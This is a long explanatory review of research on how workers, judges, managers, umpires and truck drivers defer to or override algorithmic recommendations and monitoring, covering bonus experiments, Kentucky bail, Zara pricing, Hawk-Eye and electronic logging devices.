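*When Thinking Pays Off* changes what people earn while keeping the AI the same. Most pay schemes reward a correct answer equally whether the worker found it or accepted it from the AI, so she has no reward for the extra effort of solving the problem. To correct this, the employer can pay her a bonus *b* whenever she solves it herself and gets it right. Let *A* be the AI's chance of being right, *H* the worker's own chance, *c* the cost of her effort and *S* the difference to her between a right and a wrong answer. She accepts the AI's answer when:

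*A* ≥ *H* + (*b* × *H* − *c*) / *S*

Suppose she is right 90 per cent of the time, the effort costs her 1.8 and *S* is 10. Without a bonus, she accepts any AI answer that is at least 72 per cent likely to be right. A bonus of 2 exactly offsets her effort, because she expects to collect it nine times in ten. She then accepts the AI's answer only when it is at least as likely to be right as her own. A bonus of 5 is so large that she solves every problem herself, even when she knows the AI is right.

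The researchers recruited 180 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. Each picture appeared with the AI's answer and its confidence level. Participants could accept that answer or classify the picture themselves on another screen, where the AI's answer was hidden. The researchers chose ten pictures on which people usually did better than the AI, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which they were about equal.

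The static scheme paid a bonus for solving any picture correctly. The dynamic scheme paid a larger bonus, but only on the 15 pictures where the AI's confidence was below 50 per cent. All three schemes paid a maximum of £1.80, on top of a fixed £1 for taking part.

| | Standard pay | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself | None | 3p | 6p when AI confidence is low |
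| AI answers accepted without trying to solve the picture | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Pictures completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced deference, but only the dynamic one made people more accurate overall. Its effect was largest where people had an advantage over the AI, but it also discouraged some sensible deference. On pictures where the AI had the advantage, people with the dynamic bonus accepted the AI's answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent under standard pay and 30 per cent with the static bonus.

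Some participants also gamed the static bonus by choosing to solve a picture themselves and then entering the answer the AI had just given them. The rate was 45.4 per cent with the static bonus, 31.8 per cent with the dynamic bonus and 17.3 per cent under standard pay. These figures probably include people who examined the picture and agreed with the AI, since nobody on standard pay could gain by copying. But some participants told the researchers that they had chosen to solve pictures to collect the bonus, even when they thought the AI was right.

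The fall in deference is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that accuracy improved is weaker. The gain was one percentage point, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which a simple comparison between two groups of 60 could not normally distinguish from chance. The paper reports the gain as highly significant after giving more weight to participants whose results were measured more precisely.

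The dynamic bonus also slowed people down, partly because they found the work more mentally demanding. Multiplying average accuracy by the number of pictures completed gives roughly 16 correct answers per person under standard pay, 17 with the static bonus and 15 with the dynamic one. An employer that looked only at correct answers per shift might choose the static scheme, which had the lowest accuracy and the most gaming.

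A five-minute countdown resembles a quota, but these participants had no manager and no job to lose. The dynamic scheme also requires that the AI's stated confidence be a good guide to its accuracy, and that the employer learn the right answers in time to base pay on them.

### Better AI and less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua kept the pay scheme the same and varied the quality of the AI. He paid 181 recruiters from an online freelance platform an average of $40.25 an hour to decide which of 44 applicants for a software engineering job to interview. They could earn up to $20 more for accuracy. He told them to consider only mathematical ability, which he could check because he had built the applications from a survey that tested adults' skills.

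Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or almost always, and they knew which kind they had. After 12 practice decisions with feedback, they made 32 decisions without feedback. The main results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

Recruiters followed the 75 per cent AI in about 53 per cent of cases and the 85 per cent AI in about 74 per cent. They spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, about 30 with the 75 per cent AI and 19 with the 85 per cent AI. The models predict this difference in effort between the two AI groups, because checking a more reliable system finds fewer errors. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

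Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions, but that depends on how he measures accuracy. On a ten-point scale that also accounts for recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker, 75 per cent AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline significant difference. On the simpler measure of whether recruiters made the right decision, the groups scored about 75 and 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

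Inattentive deference also can't explain the whole result. Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time, instead of about 74, if they had copied every recommendation. They spent too little time to tell good advice from bad, but they still rejected about 26 recommendations in every 100, and about 18 of those rejections must have been wrong. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI rejected about 47 in every 100 and were right to do so about half the time, so they did roughly as well as the AI alone.

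More experienced recruiters accounted for much of the benefit from the weaker AI. But when the AI was almost always right, they were less accurate than novices because they were more inclined to trust their own judgement.

This experiment is closer to real employment than the picture task because the recruiters did familiar work for what they believed was a consultancy with corporate clients. But they worked for about an hour and were all offered the same accuracy bonus, so the experiment can't show how monitoring changes effort. It does show that people offered the same bonus can check more or less depending on how reliable they believe the system is.

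### Overrides that protect a working relationship

Managers may reject a recommendation because of how they expect someone else to react to it. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys, published in *The Accounting Review*. They asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee. An algorithm scored customer relationships, and each manager could use or ignore its rating.

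About 60 per cent of the managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42 per cent did when it recommended a low one. Their reluctance to use a low rating was associated with concern about damaging their relationship with the employee, rather than a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed. In terms of the earlier model, accepting a low rating had a social downside even if the rating was right.

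A company that measured only how often managers overrode the algorithm could mistake selective overrides for independent judgement. Demanding more agreement could make things worse if managers then accepted low ratings they had good reason to question. Comparing how often managers reject high and low ratings would reveal more, and Humphreys recommends that organisations look for selective overrides.

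The experiment also varied how much control managers had. Letting them alter the final score did not make them more willing to use an algorithm that gave a low rating. Letting them change how much weight it gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised use to 63 per cent and removed the gap. The researchers attribute this increase to managers feeling that they understood the calculation. They found that neither a general sense of autonomy nor time spent experimenting with the algorithm explained it.

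A manager who can change the algorithm's weights may be able to adjust them until the rating is easier to deliver, and a log would still record that she used the algorithm. Higher use is therefore a good result only if the ratings remain accurate. The employee was also imaginary, and managers who have to give a low rating in person may be even more reluctant.

### When the bot has the authority

In other settings, the software evaluates the worker. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* describes a January 2026 *MIS Quarterly* study of ClueBot, a program that removed vandalism from Wikipedia. The researchers analysed several weeks of public debate in 2010, when Wikipedia was deciding whether to approve the bot, and did not run an experiment.

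ClueBot could overrule Wikipedia's human editors, and they objected. They couldn't alter the bot themselves, but they could appeal to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do. In response, the bot's developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Error rates later fell. The editors' resistance improved the software, which an individual override usually cannot do. But they were volunteers who argued in public and risked no wages, so an employee who objects to a monitoring system may find it much harder to get the same result.

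*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) reports a controlled experiment comparing management by a person, an algorithm, and an algorithm with a human overseer. Its preliminary findings suggest that adding the overseer can improve decisions and increase workers' trust. The experiment does not vary what an employer records about the overseer.

### What employers record and whether they record it

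These results suggest that what an employer measures matters more than whether it measures anything. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, all three groups were timed in the same way and could earn the same maximum pay, yet changing which answers earned a bonus reduced deference from about half of all cases to between 13 and 20 per cent. The two bonuses had different effects on accuracy. In the forecasting tournament, people with the same guidelines performed differently depending on whether they were held accountable for their method or their results.

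The comparison is less one-sided than this suggests, because forecasters in Chang and colleagues' study who were not accountable at all did worse than those who were. In the combat task, making students accountable removed the extra errors caused by a less reliable aid. Almost any kind of monitoring may get people to pay attention when they otherwise have no reason to, as is often true of students and online workers. Employees already have a job to protect, so the choice of measure may matter more for them. To establish this, an experiment would have to compare employees under different kinds of monitoring with employees under none.

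None of these experiments randomly assigned whether overseers' agreement with the AI was recorded. The static bonus comes closest. It rewarded people for not pressing the accept button, as a manager might if they suspected that high agreement meant idleness. Participants pressed the button far less often, but they frequently gave the AI's answer anyway and were no more accurate. The more common worry is that staff will defer if managers treat disagreement as error. To test this, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same cases, including some planted errors, and tell only one group that a supervisor will see how often they disagree with the AI. Comparing how many planted errors each group accepts would show the effect of the monitoring.

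## Records of decisions by judges, managers and umpires

Most participants in these experiments could forget their decisions once the session ended. By contrast, a judge who releases the wrong defendant may read about it in the newspaper, and a shop manager who sets the wrong prices may earn less that year. Courts, companies and sports bodies record such decisions, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, often with the software's recommendations. But the records don't include motives. A judge who followed a recommendation may have found it convincing, had no time to think about it or wanted to share the blame.

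Researchers can rule out some explanations when a rule changes for some cases but not for others. If a court introduces recommendations for one group of defendants, and decisions about that group then diverge from decisions about everyone else, the recommendations probably caused the divergence. A cut-off score also helps. If software recommends release at a score of 13 but not at 14, defendants with those two scores are nearly alike, so a sharp difference in their release rates probably comes from the recommendation.

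### Bail decisions in Kentucky

In 2011, a court officer in Kentucky would telephone a judge within a day of an arrest, and the judge would decide in a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer had a score from 0 to 24 that predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, but the judge heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for the rest. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

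*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, and the scoring method stayed the same, so the recommendation contained no new information about the defendant. Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants.

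Albright then compared defendants on either side of the line between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail than those just above it. Some of this gap had other causes, because a score of 14 also changed the label from moderate to high, and defendants with that score more often had an earlier felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. This is an increase of about 40 per cent, since judges gave only 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 release without money bail.

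The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which some had not done before. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases, and adjusted the effect of the recommendation to between 30 and 40 per cent. The pre-law estimate is imprecise because it covers less than three months. A simpler check also suggests that the recommendation itself had an effect. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, for whom the risk level only confirmed what was already obvious to the judge.

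Albright argues that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended the release. In the earlier model, this lowers *F*, the blame for following a wrong recommendation. If *F* falls from 10 to 5 while *V* stays at 10 and overriding takes no effort, the judge overrides only when she thinks the recommendation is more than 67 per cent likely to be wrong, instead of 50 per cent. The work of overriding can hardly explain the result, since an override took only a few words.

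Fear of blame is only one possible explanation. Judges may also have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked, or may have learned how much risk the legislature considered acceptable. The records can't distinguish between these explanations. Another version of Albright's abstract says more loosely that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which is consistent with all three.

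The effect also faded. According to The Intercept (2020), a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found a 13-point increase in release without bail in the months after the law, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. If the recommendation had given judges lasting protection from blame, the increase should have persisted. Perhaps judges paid attention to the law while it was new, then noticed that nothing happened to colleagues who ignored it. But Kentucky stopped using that version of the score in mid-2013, so the change of tool may partly explain the decline.

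Even at its strongest, the law left judges free to disagree, and they often did. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37 per cent of defendants with low or moderate risk. If judges had followed every recommendation, the share of these defendants who left jail before trial would have risen by 37 points, but it rose by only 4, from 63 to 67 per cent. Release without money bail rose by more, presumably because some of the defendants would have paid bail anyway.

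Albright cites two related findings. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases, none involving AI, in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Recommendations that were too high and ones that were too low both affected the sentences judges gave. Hausman (2024) found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement released half as many people after its risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the loss of the recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

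### Scrutiny from voters

Judges answer to voters and the press, not to a manager who reviews their overrides. The public mostly learns of an error when a released defendant commits a crime, because a jailed defendant can't prove that he would have behaved. Albright mentions a prosecutor in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal after a man free on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained that the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. In such a climate, *V* is high for anyone who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain.

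Elections raise scrutiny of judges for a few months and then end, so they can be used to test its effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The rates at which defendants missed court or got into trouble before trial changed little. If scrutiny had made judges better at choosing whom to detain, these rates should have fallen.

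This is the clearest evidence in the court records that people defer more when they expect others to judge them, and that this deference doesn't necessarily improve results. It is uncertain how far this applies to employees. A judge risks losing office in a single public vote, whereas an employee's overrides might count for a small part of an annual review. An employee's manager may also understand the cases well enough to recognise a sensible override, which a voter usually can't.

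### The case for recording overrides

The best argument for monitoring overrides is that many are bad. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

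Hiring managers have a similar record. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. Relying on the scores better identified workers who would stay longer. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or error, not only because they have information the test doesn't capture.

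Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested how merchants' freedom to overrule a data-driven tool affected profit at a car parts retailer. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, list the experiment among several studies that link departures from a tool or procedure to worse outcomes.

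An employer that keeps no record of overrides can't tell which employees judge cases well. If it recorded overrides and their results, it could leave those employees alone, show the others where they go wrong, and let the software decide the cases in which nobody improves on it. Monitoring can also improve behaviour when everyone agrees on the right procedure. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite work by Staats and colleagues (2016), who found that monitoring made healthcare workers comply more with a prescribed process.

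Evidence that people override badly does not show that recording their overrides would improve their decisions. Neither the bail study nor the hiring study compared people whose employer examined their overrides with people whose employer did not. The compliance study did examine monitoring, but it concerned safety procedures that staff were supposed to follow every time, whereas an overseer is supposed to depart from the system when it is wrong.

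Identifying who overrides well also takes more data than most employers have. Suppose one manager overrides 40 recommendations a year and is right 60 per cent of the time, or about 24 times. A colleague whose overrides are no better than coin tosses will be right 20 times on average, but will reach 24 or more in about one year out of seven. An employer that ranked managers on a single year would often mistake luck for skill, even if it eventually learned whether each override was right.

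If the employer stops trying to tell good overrides from bad ones and discourages them all, it may still gain on average where most overrides are bad, but it will also lose the best ones. According to Angelova and colleagues' 2023 paper, the judges who beat the algorithm were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked, and less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, suggests that managers improved on the software's forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were very uncertain, but did harm when they were under pressure from other people in the business or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. If so, preventing bad overrides is partly up to whoever applies the pressure, and a log that counts overrides without noting the circumstances would make the manager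 seem solely to blame.

### Price recommendations at Zara

The fashion retailer Zara got its managers to agree with its pricing software more often by changing what they saw on the screen. Each country manager sets the prices for end-of-season sales, usually once a week. In 2008 Zara tested a program that recommended the prices likely to bring in the most revenue, and clearance revenue in the two trial countries rose by 5.8 per cent. Zara paid managers in proportion to the revenue they brought in, so it expected them to follow the program once it was available.

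Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that during Zara's winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61 per cent of a computer program's price recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46 per cent. These figures may overstate the program's influence, since a manager who set the recommended price may already have had that price in mind.

The managers kept to their old rule of thumb of cutting the price of anything that would not sell out by the end of the sale. The program recommended leaving some stock unsold if that brought in more money. Its median recommendation was no price change, while the median manager's decision was a cut of about 20 per cent. Each extra week the stock would last made managers about 1 percentage point more likely to reject the recommendation. Paying managers for results was therefore not enough to change their decisions,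 because they misjudged which decisions would produce those results.

Managers of Zara's own shops became more likely to override the program when they had more prices to set, by 2.6 points for each additional price category, while franchise managers became slightly less likely to, by 1.5 points. The old rule of thumb included merging categories to reduce the number of prices, and the managers of Zara's own shops may have fallen back on it when they were busy. The franchise managers seem to have relied on the program instead. People under time pressure may therefore return to an old habit rather than accept the software's recommendation.

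In summer 2011 Zara changed its display to show managers the revenue from their clearance sales as a share of what the stock would have earned at full price. This made no clear difference. In summer 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same products in the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, compared with managers of Zara's own shops. Agreement rose by 15 points among the quarter of managers who had agreed with the program least, and fell by almost 5 points among the quarter who had agreed with it most. Unusually high and low figures tend to move towards the average anyway, so the new display may not explain all of that pattern.

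Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but Zara gave the new display to everyone at once, so other changes may have contributed. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recommend helping managers understand the software rather than monitoring their agreement or forcing them to agree. Their results support the first half of that advice but provide no evidence on the second, because Zara deliberately let managers disagree and did not penalise them for it.

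Colleagues may still have monitored some managers informally. The managers of Zara's own shops worked together at headquarters in Spain, where colleagues could see whether they used the program. They followed it more than the franchise managers did, but Zara also required them to use it, while franchises were free to ignore it, so the influence of colleagues is hard to measure.

### Tennis umpires and public correction

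In tennis, software checks the umpire after the decision. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge an umpire's call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye showed on a large screen where the ball had landed. If the call was wrong, the system overturned it in front of the crowd. Umpires made each call without a recommendation from the software, but they knew a player might challenge it.

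*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 men's tennis matches without player challenges and 589 with them to measure how challenges affected umpires' calls. It adjusts for the position and speed of the ball, the score and the type of match. The comparison was possible because Hawk-Eye had already recorded matches at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. Hawk-Eye tracked every ball, so the researchers could also count mistakes that nobody challenged.

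| Umpires' original calls | Change once players could challenge |
|---|---|
| Wrongly called "in", ball up to 20 mm outside the line | Up 8.6 percentage points |
| Wrongly called "out", ball up to 20 mm inside the line | Down 4.1 points |
| All mistakes within 100 mm of the line | Down 1.1 points, not statistically significant |
| The same, leaving out serves | Down 2.3 points, borderline significant |

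The total number of mistakes changed little or fell slightly, but umpires wrongly called more balls in and fewer out. Almog and colleagues link this shift to what happens after a reversal. Correcting a wrong "in" call normally settles who won the point. After a wrong "out" call, play has already stopped, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument.

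The figures on corrections fit this explanation. Challenges corrected about 34 per cent of balls wrongly called in and about 22 per cent of those wrongly called out. Umpires called more balls in even though mistakes of that kind were more likely to be corrected, so they seem to have cared more about how unpleasant a correction would be than about how likely it was. After a reversal, they also shifted their later calls in the same match away from the kind of call that had been overturned, and the shift was stronger when they had wrongly called a ball out.

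The evidence has some weaknesses. Nearly all the matches without challenges were played earlier, at only seven tournaments, and the data don't identify individual umpires. When Almog and colleagues limited the comparison to tournaments they observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30 per cent smaller and no longer statistically significant.

The effect of the shift depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If both kinds are equally harmful and correcting them has no drawbacks, the change in umpires' behaviour makes the system worth about 32 per cent more than if they had carried on as before. But if a ball wrongly called in does more than about four times as much harm as one wrongly called out, the change makes the system worth less. A benefits office could face the same problem. If recovering money from someone who should not have received it takes months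 of dispute, while a wrongly refused claimant gets paid after an appeal, staff who expect a review may start refusing doubtful claims. More people in need could then go without, even if the overall error rate stayed the same.

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. Players can challenge an umpire's call on whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, and an automated system can overturn it. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4.1 million pitches since 2015. By 24 August 2026, players had challenged 8,447 calls, and the system had overturned just over half. Umpires' calls moved closer to the automated strike zone than the trend in earlier seasons would predict. Umpires also treated players of different status more equally, which suggests that review can reduce favouritism.

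The league adopted a new definition of the strike zone at the same time, so umpires may have responded to the definition, to the threat of a challenge or to both. After being overruled, umpires adjusted their next calls near the edge where they had made the mistake, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. An employer that corrects staff occasionally might see the same brief improvement, particularly if it corrects only the cases that someone complains about.

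### When the employer is watching

The tennis umpires that Almog and colleagues studied faced public embarrassment more than professional consequences. Good performance could earn them places in the later rounds of a tournament, but for the first couple of years, officials did not use Hawk-Eye's measurements to evaluate them. Baseball is closer to workplace monitoring because, before the challenge system, it used cameras called QuesTec to monitor umpires' calls. Lee and colleagues report that a study by Bradbury found some evidence that umpires shirked less under QuesTec. Bradbury also stressed how responsive umpires were to instructions the league had already given. If clear instructions would have changed the calls anyway, the cameras may explain only part of the change.

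Monitoring can also make people rely on software less. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment by Almog (2025) in which workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Judges did the opposite before an election. Workers may expect an evaluator to think less of them for relying on AI, whereas a judge who rejects a recommendation to detain expects voters to blame her if the defendant commits a crime.

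The records from Kentucky and Zara don't show which of these worries is more common at work, because they contain people's decisions but not what they expected to happen as a result. To find out, a researcher would need to know when an employer began to examine overrides, which staff knew about it, and whether those who overrode more often later lost bonuses, promotions or jobs. An employer that introduced such monitoring in some offices a year before others would already have most of this information. It could compare the offices the way Albright compared defendants, provided it also checked a sample of the recommendations nobody had overridden.

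## Truck and van drivers under electronic logs and cameras

American trucking companies adopted electronic logging devices (ELDs) at different times. Many of the largest installed them years before 18 December 2017, when the US government began to require them in nearly all long-haul trucks. Smaller companies mostly waited until they had to. Researchers could therefore compare drivers who had just come under monitoring with drivers who had been monitored for years.

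An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to a truck's engine and automatically records driving time. It does not use AI or make recommendations. But some dispatchers began treating the hours left on the log as proof that a driver could keep going. A driver who stopped because he was tired then had to contradict a number on his employer's screen, much as an overseer contradicts an AI's recommendation. Employers also connected AI cameras to the same systems, and someone has to accept or reject the cameras' reports.

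### Hours limits and what the log records

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) limits how long drivers may work. According to its *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a driver carrying goods may drive at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, all within 14 hours of coming on duty. Breaks do not normally extend the 14 hours, so a driver who waits four hours at a loading dock can drive for at most ten. He must take a 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving, and he may not drive after 60 hours on duty in 7 days or 70 hours in 8. Adverse driving conditions allow him up to two extra hours a day. Drivers who stay within 150 air miles of their base and return within 14 hours do not have to keep electronic logs, which exempts many local delivery drivers.

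FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) sets the current terms for breaks, short trips and adverse conditions. CivicShield's *What Are the Hours-of-Service Limits for Truck Drivers?* reports that the limits had not changed in 2026, while the agency tested more flexible rest and duty periods in small pilot programmes.

The driver records in the ELD whether he is off duty, in the sleeper berth, driving, or on duty but not driving. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the device to add the date, time, location, engine hours, mileage and the identities of the driver, truck and company. It records these details whenever his status changes or the engine starts or stops, and at least once an hour while the truck is moving. During authorised personal trips, it records the location only to within about ten miles. The automatically recorded data don't show how tired the driver is. According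 to FMCSA's *FAQ*, an ELD doesn't have to identify violations of the hours limits, although some manufacturers add this feature.

Drivers must check each day's record, correct any errors, explain every change in a note and select "Agree" to certify that the record is true. Their employer can propose changes only after they have submitted it. FMCSA's *ELD FAQ 48* (2017) gives the example of a driver who logged training time as off duty and a company that wants to count it as work. The change takes effect only if the driver accepts it and certifies the record again. The device keeps the original record either way, and nobody can reduce the driving time it recorded while the truck was moving.

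These rules give the driver more authority over his own record than many overseers have over an AI recommendation. The employer is not allowed to coerce him into a false certification, and the ELD record shows if he refuses to recertify. But a driver who depends on the company for his next load may still press "Agree" to whatever it proposes.

### From the mandated log to the employer's own monitoring

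The government required a fairly simple device, but companies usually buy it as part of a larger fleet management system. Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University, compares this in Odd Lots' *Transcript* to a law that makes everyone buy a phone for calls, when nearly every phone on sale also has a camera and an internet connection. The systems commonly let the office exchange messages with drivers and see their speed, fuel use, hard braking and unsignalled lane changes. These extra features add little to the cost once a company has to pay for the hardware.

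Companies turn this data into scorecards and rankings. One company that delivered to restaurants gave its best drivers gift certificates for those restaurants. Another paid drivers' wives small bonuses, in the wives' own names, when the drivers saved fuel, so that the wives would take an interest in the scores. Amazon uses ranking boards in its warehouses too, according to UC Riverside's *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI* (2026). American Affairs' *Panopticons of the Interstate*, a trucker's review of Levy's book, quotes her account of a product that searches drivers' hours for signs they are about to quit.

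People still make the decisions that matter most for safety. The driver must stop when he is unfit to drive, even if he has legal hours left. The dispatcher chooses whether to press him, wait, or give the load to another driver. A safety manager decides whether a camera alert shows real danger, and a roadside inspector decides whether to accept the log as accurate.

### What Levy saw at truck stops and trucking firms

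Levy began her research in 2011, after hearing a radio report about truckers who opposed the proposed mandate. She did most of her fieldwork from 2011 to 2014, while some firms still used paper logs and others had switched to electronic ones. She told Overdrive, in *Truckers 'canaries' in the tech coal mine*, that she visited four trucking firms and a couple of dozen truck stops. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scripturient Interview* (2023), she held many of her first interviews in truck-stop bars because drivers on a break there would not lose money by talking to her, and a bartender introduced her to regulars. She also read product manuals, went to regulatory meetings and interviewed more drivers after the mandate took effect. Her book, *Data Driven*, came out in 2022.

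Drivers whom a bartender recommends are not a random sample, so Levy's methods can't establish how common any practice is, but they are well suited to finding out how people use a device in ways not described in its manual. Device makers wanted her to tell them how drivers were cheating, but she refused because she thought it would misuse what drivers had told her.

Her best-known example of a dispatcher using data against a driver comes from messages printed in 2013 by *Land Line*, a trucking magazine. One afternoon a dispatcher messaged a driver repeatedly, sometimes only a minute apart, asking why he wasn't moving. He replied that he couldn't talk and sleep at the same time. The dispatcher answered that the driver had hours left and was going to miss the delivery. When the driver later reported a bad storm, the dispatcher replied that the Weather Channel showed only a small shower in his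 area.

"Having hours" means being legally allowed to drive. As a Jotwell review of the book points out, the phrase leaves out whether the driver is tired, hungry or in need of a toilet. The dispatcher could check the driver's remaining hours from hundreds of miles away but not his tiredness, so the hours had more influence. Rain "in your area" was a similarly poor guide to conditions on the road in front of the truck.

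Drivers told Levy that they were the captains of their ships and had chosen the job so they could make such decisions themselves. *RoboTruckers* (Levy 2021) quotes one who objected that he knew when he needed sleep without "a black box" to tell him. He may well have been right, but a driver who knows he is tired may still keep driving. Most long-haul drivers are paid by the mile, often with nothing for waiting time. Another driver told Levy that truckers' pride in their stamina hides an economic need, because he had to drive tired to feed his family. Even if drivers could decide for themselves when to stop, the decision would not be independent, because their pay pushes them to keep driving, as the dispatcher does.

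### Workarounds that suit the employer

Some drivers tampered with the equipment, but many of the workarounds Levy describes needed the company's help. To create a "ghost log", a driver uses up his 11 permitted driving hours, signs in under another name and starts again. Some companies had spare accounts for this, left over from the vendor's demonstrations. American Affairs adds that companies encouraged drivers to log work as personal trips, or changed the log entries themselves afterwards through a back door.

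Levy was sitting with a dispatcher when a driver called to say he had run out of hours four miles from his destination. The dispatcher told him to pull over and then roll there at less than 15 miles an hour, because the device would not record that as driving. At just under that speed, the trip would take a little over 16 minutes. FMCSA now requires devices to record driving by the time a truck reaches 5 miles an hour. The same trick is still possible, but it would take at least 48 minutes, which makes it much less attractive.

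In *Cyborg Trucking* (Phenomenal World, 2022), Levy said she was surprised by how often companies accepted or encouraged resistance. They wanted drivers to comply with the rules, but they also wanted the freight to move. A driver who gets around the log may feel he has regained some independence, but often he gains the chance to work longer than the law allows. In such cases the workaround is poor evidence that he is exercising the judgement that oversight needs, because he may simply be doing what the dispatcher wants.

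The monitoring may also change which drivers remain to exercise judgement. Levy reports that experienced drivers objected to it most, while younger ones had never worked any other way. If drivers with millions of safe miles leave, the remaining workforce may defer more to the office even if no individual driver becomes more deferential. Levy acknowledges that the data on these departures are less clear than her interviews suggest.

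### How inspectors read the logs

Before electronic logging devices (ELDs), a driver handed his paper logbook out of the window. The officer could take his time studying it, question the driver about it and compare it with receipts from truck stops. Levinson (2023), in *'Data Driven' Review*, reports Levy's finding that ELDs brought officers into the cab, where the inspection became "reluctantly collaborative". Levinson says this made inspections fewer and less effective.

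Part of the problem was that manufacturers designed their screens differently. Officers who couldn't navigate a device had to ask the driver for help or gave it only a quick look. They also spent less time on the inspection because the cab was the driver's home, according to net.wars' *Data Driven*. Some drivers without an ELD noticed this and put ELD stickers on their trucks, hoping officers wouldn't check.

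A more accurate record can therefore weaken the check if the person reading it understands it less well or trusts it more. Some of these difficulties may have eased since Levy's fieldwork. ELDs must now be able to send an officer records for the current day and the previous seven electronically, and the officer uses the screen or a printout if the transfer fails.

### Fewer hours violations, more speeding

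The Department of Transportation estimated in 2015 that the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested whether it had made trucking safer, using data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared smaller carriers with eight large carriers that had installed ELDs long before the mandate. If the smaller carriers' records changed after the mandate took effect in December 2017 and the large carriers' records did not, the mandate was a likely cause.

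Drivers complied better with the hours limits after electronic logs became mandatory. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that violations fell by 43 per cent at companies with a single truck. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' article in MHL News, reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36 per cent soon after the mandate and by more than half once officials enforced it strictly.

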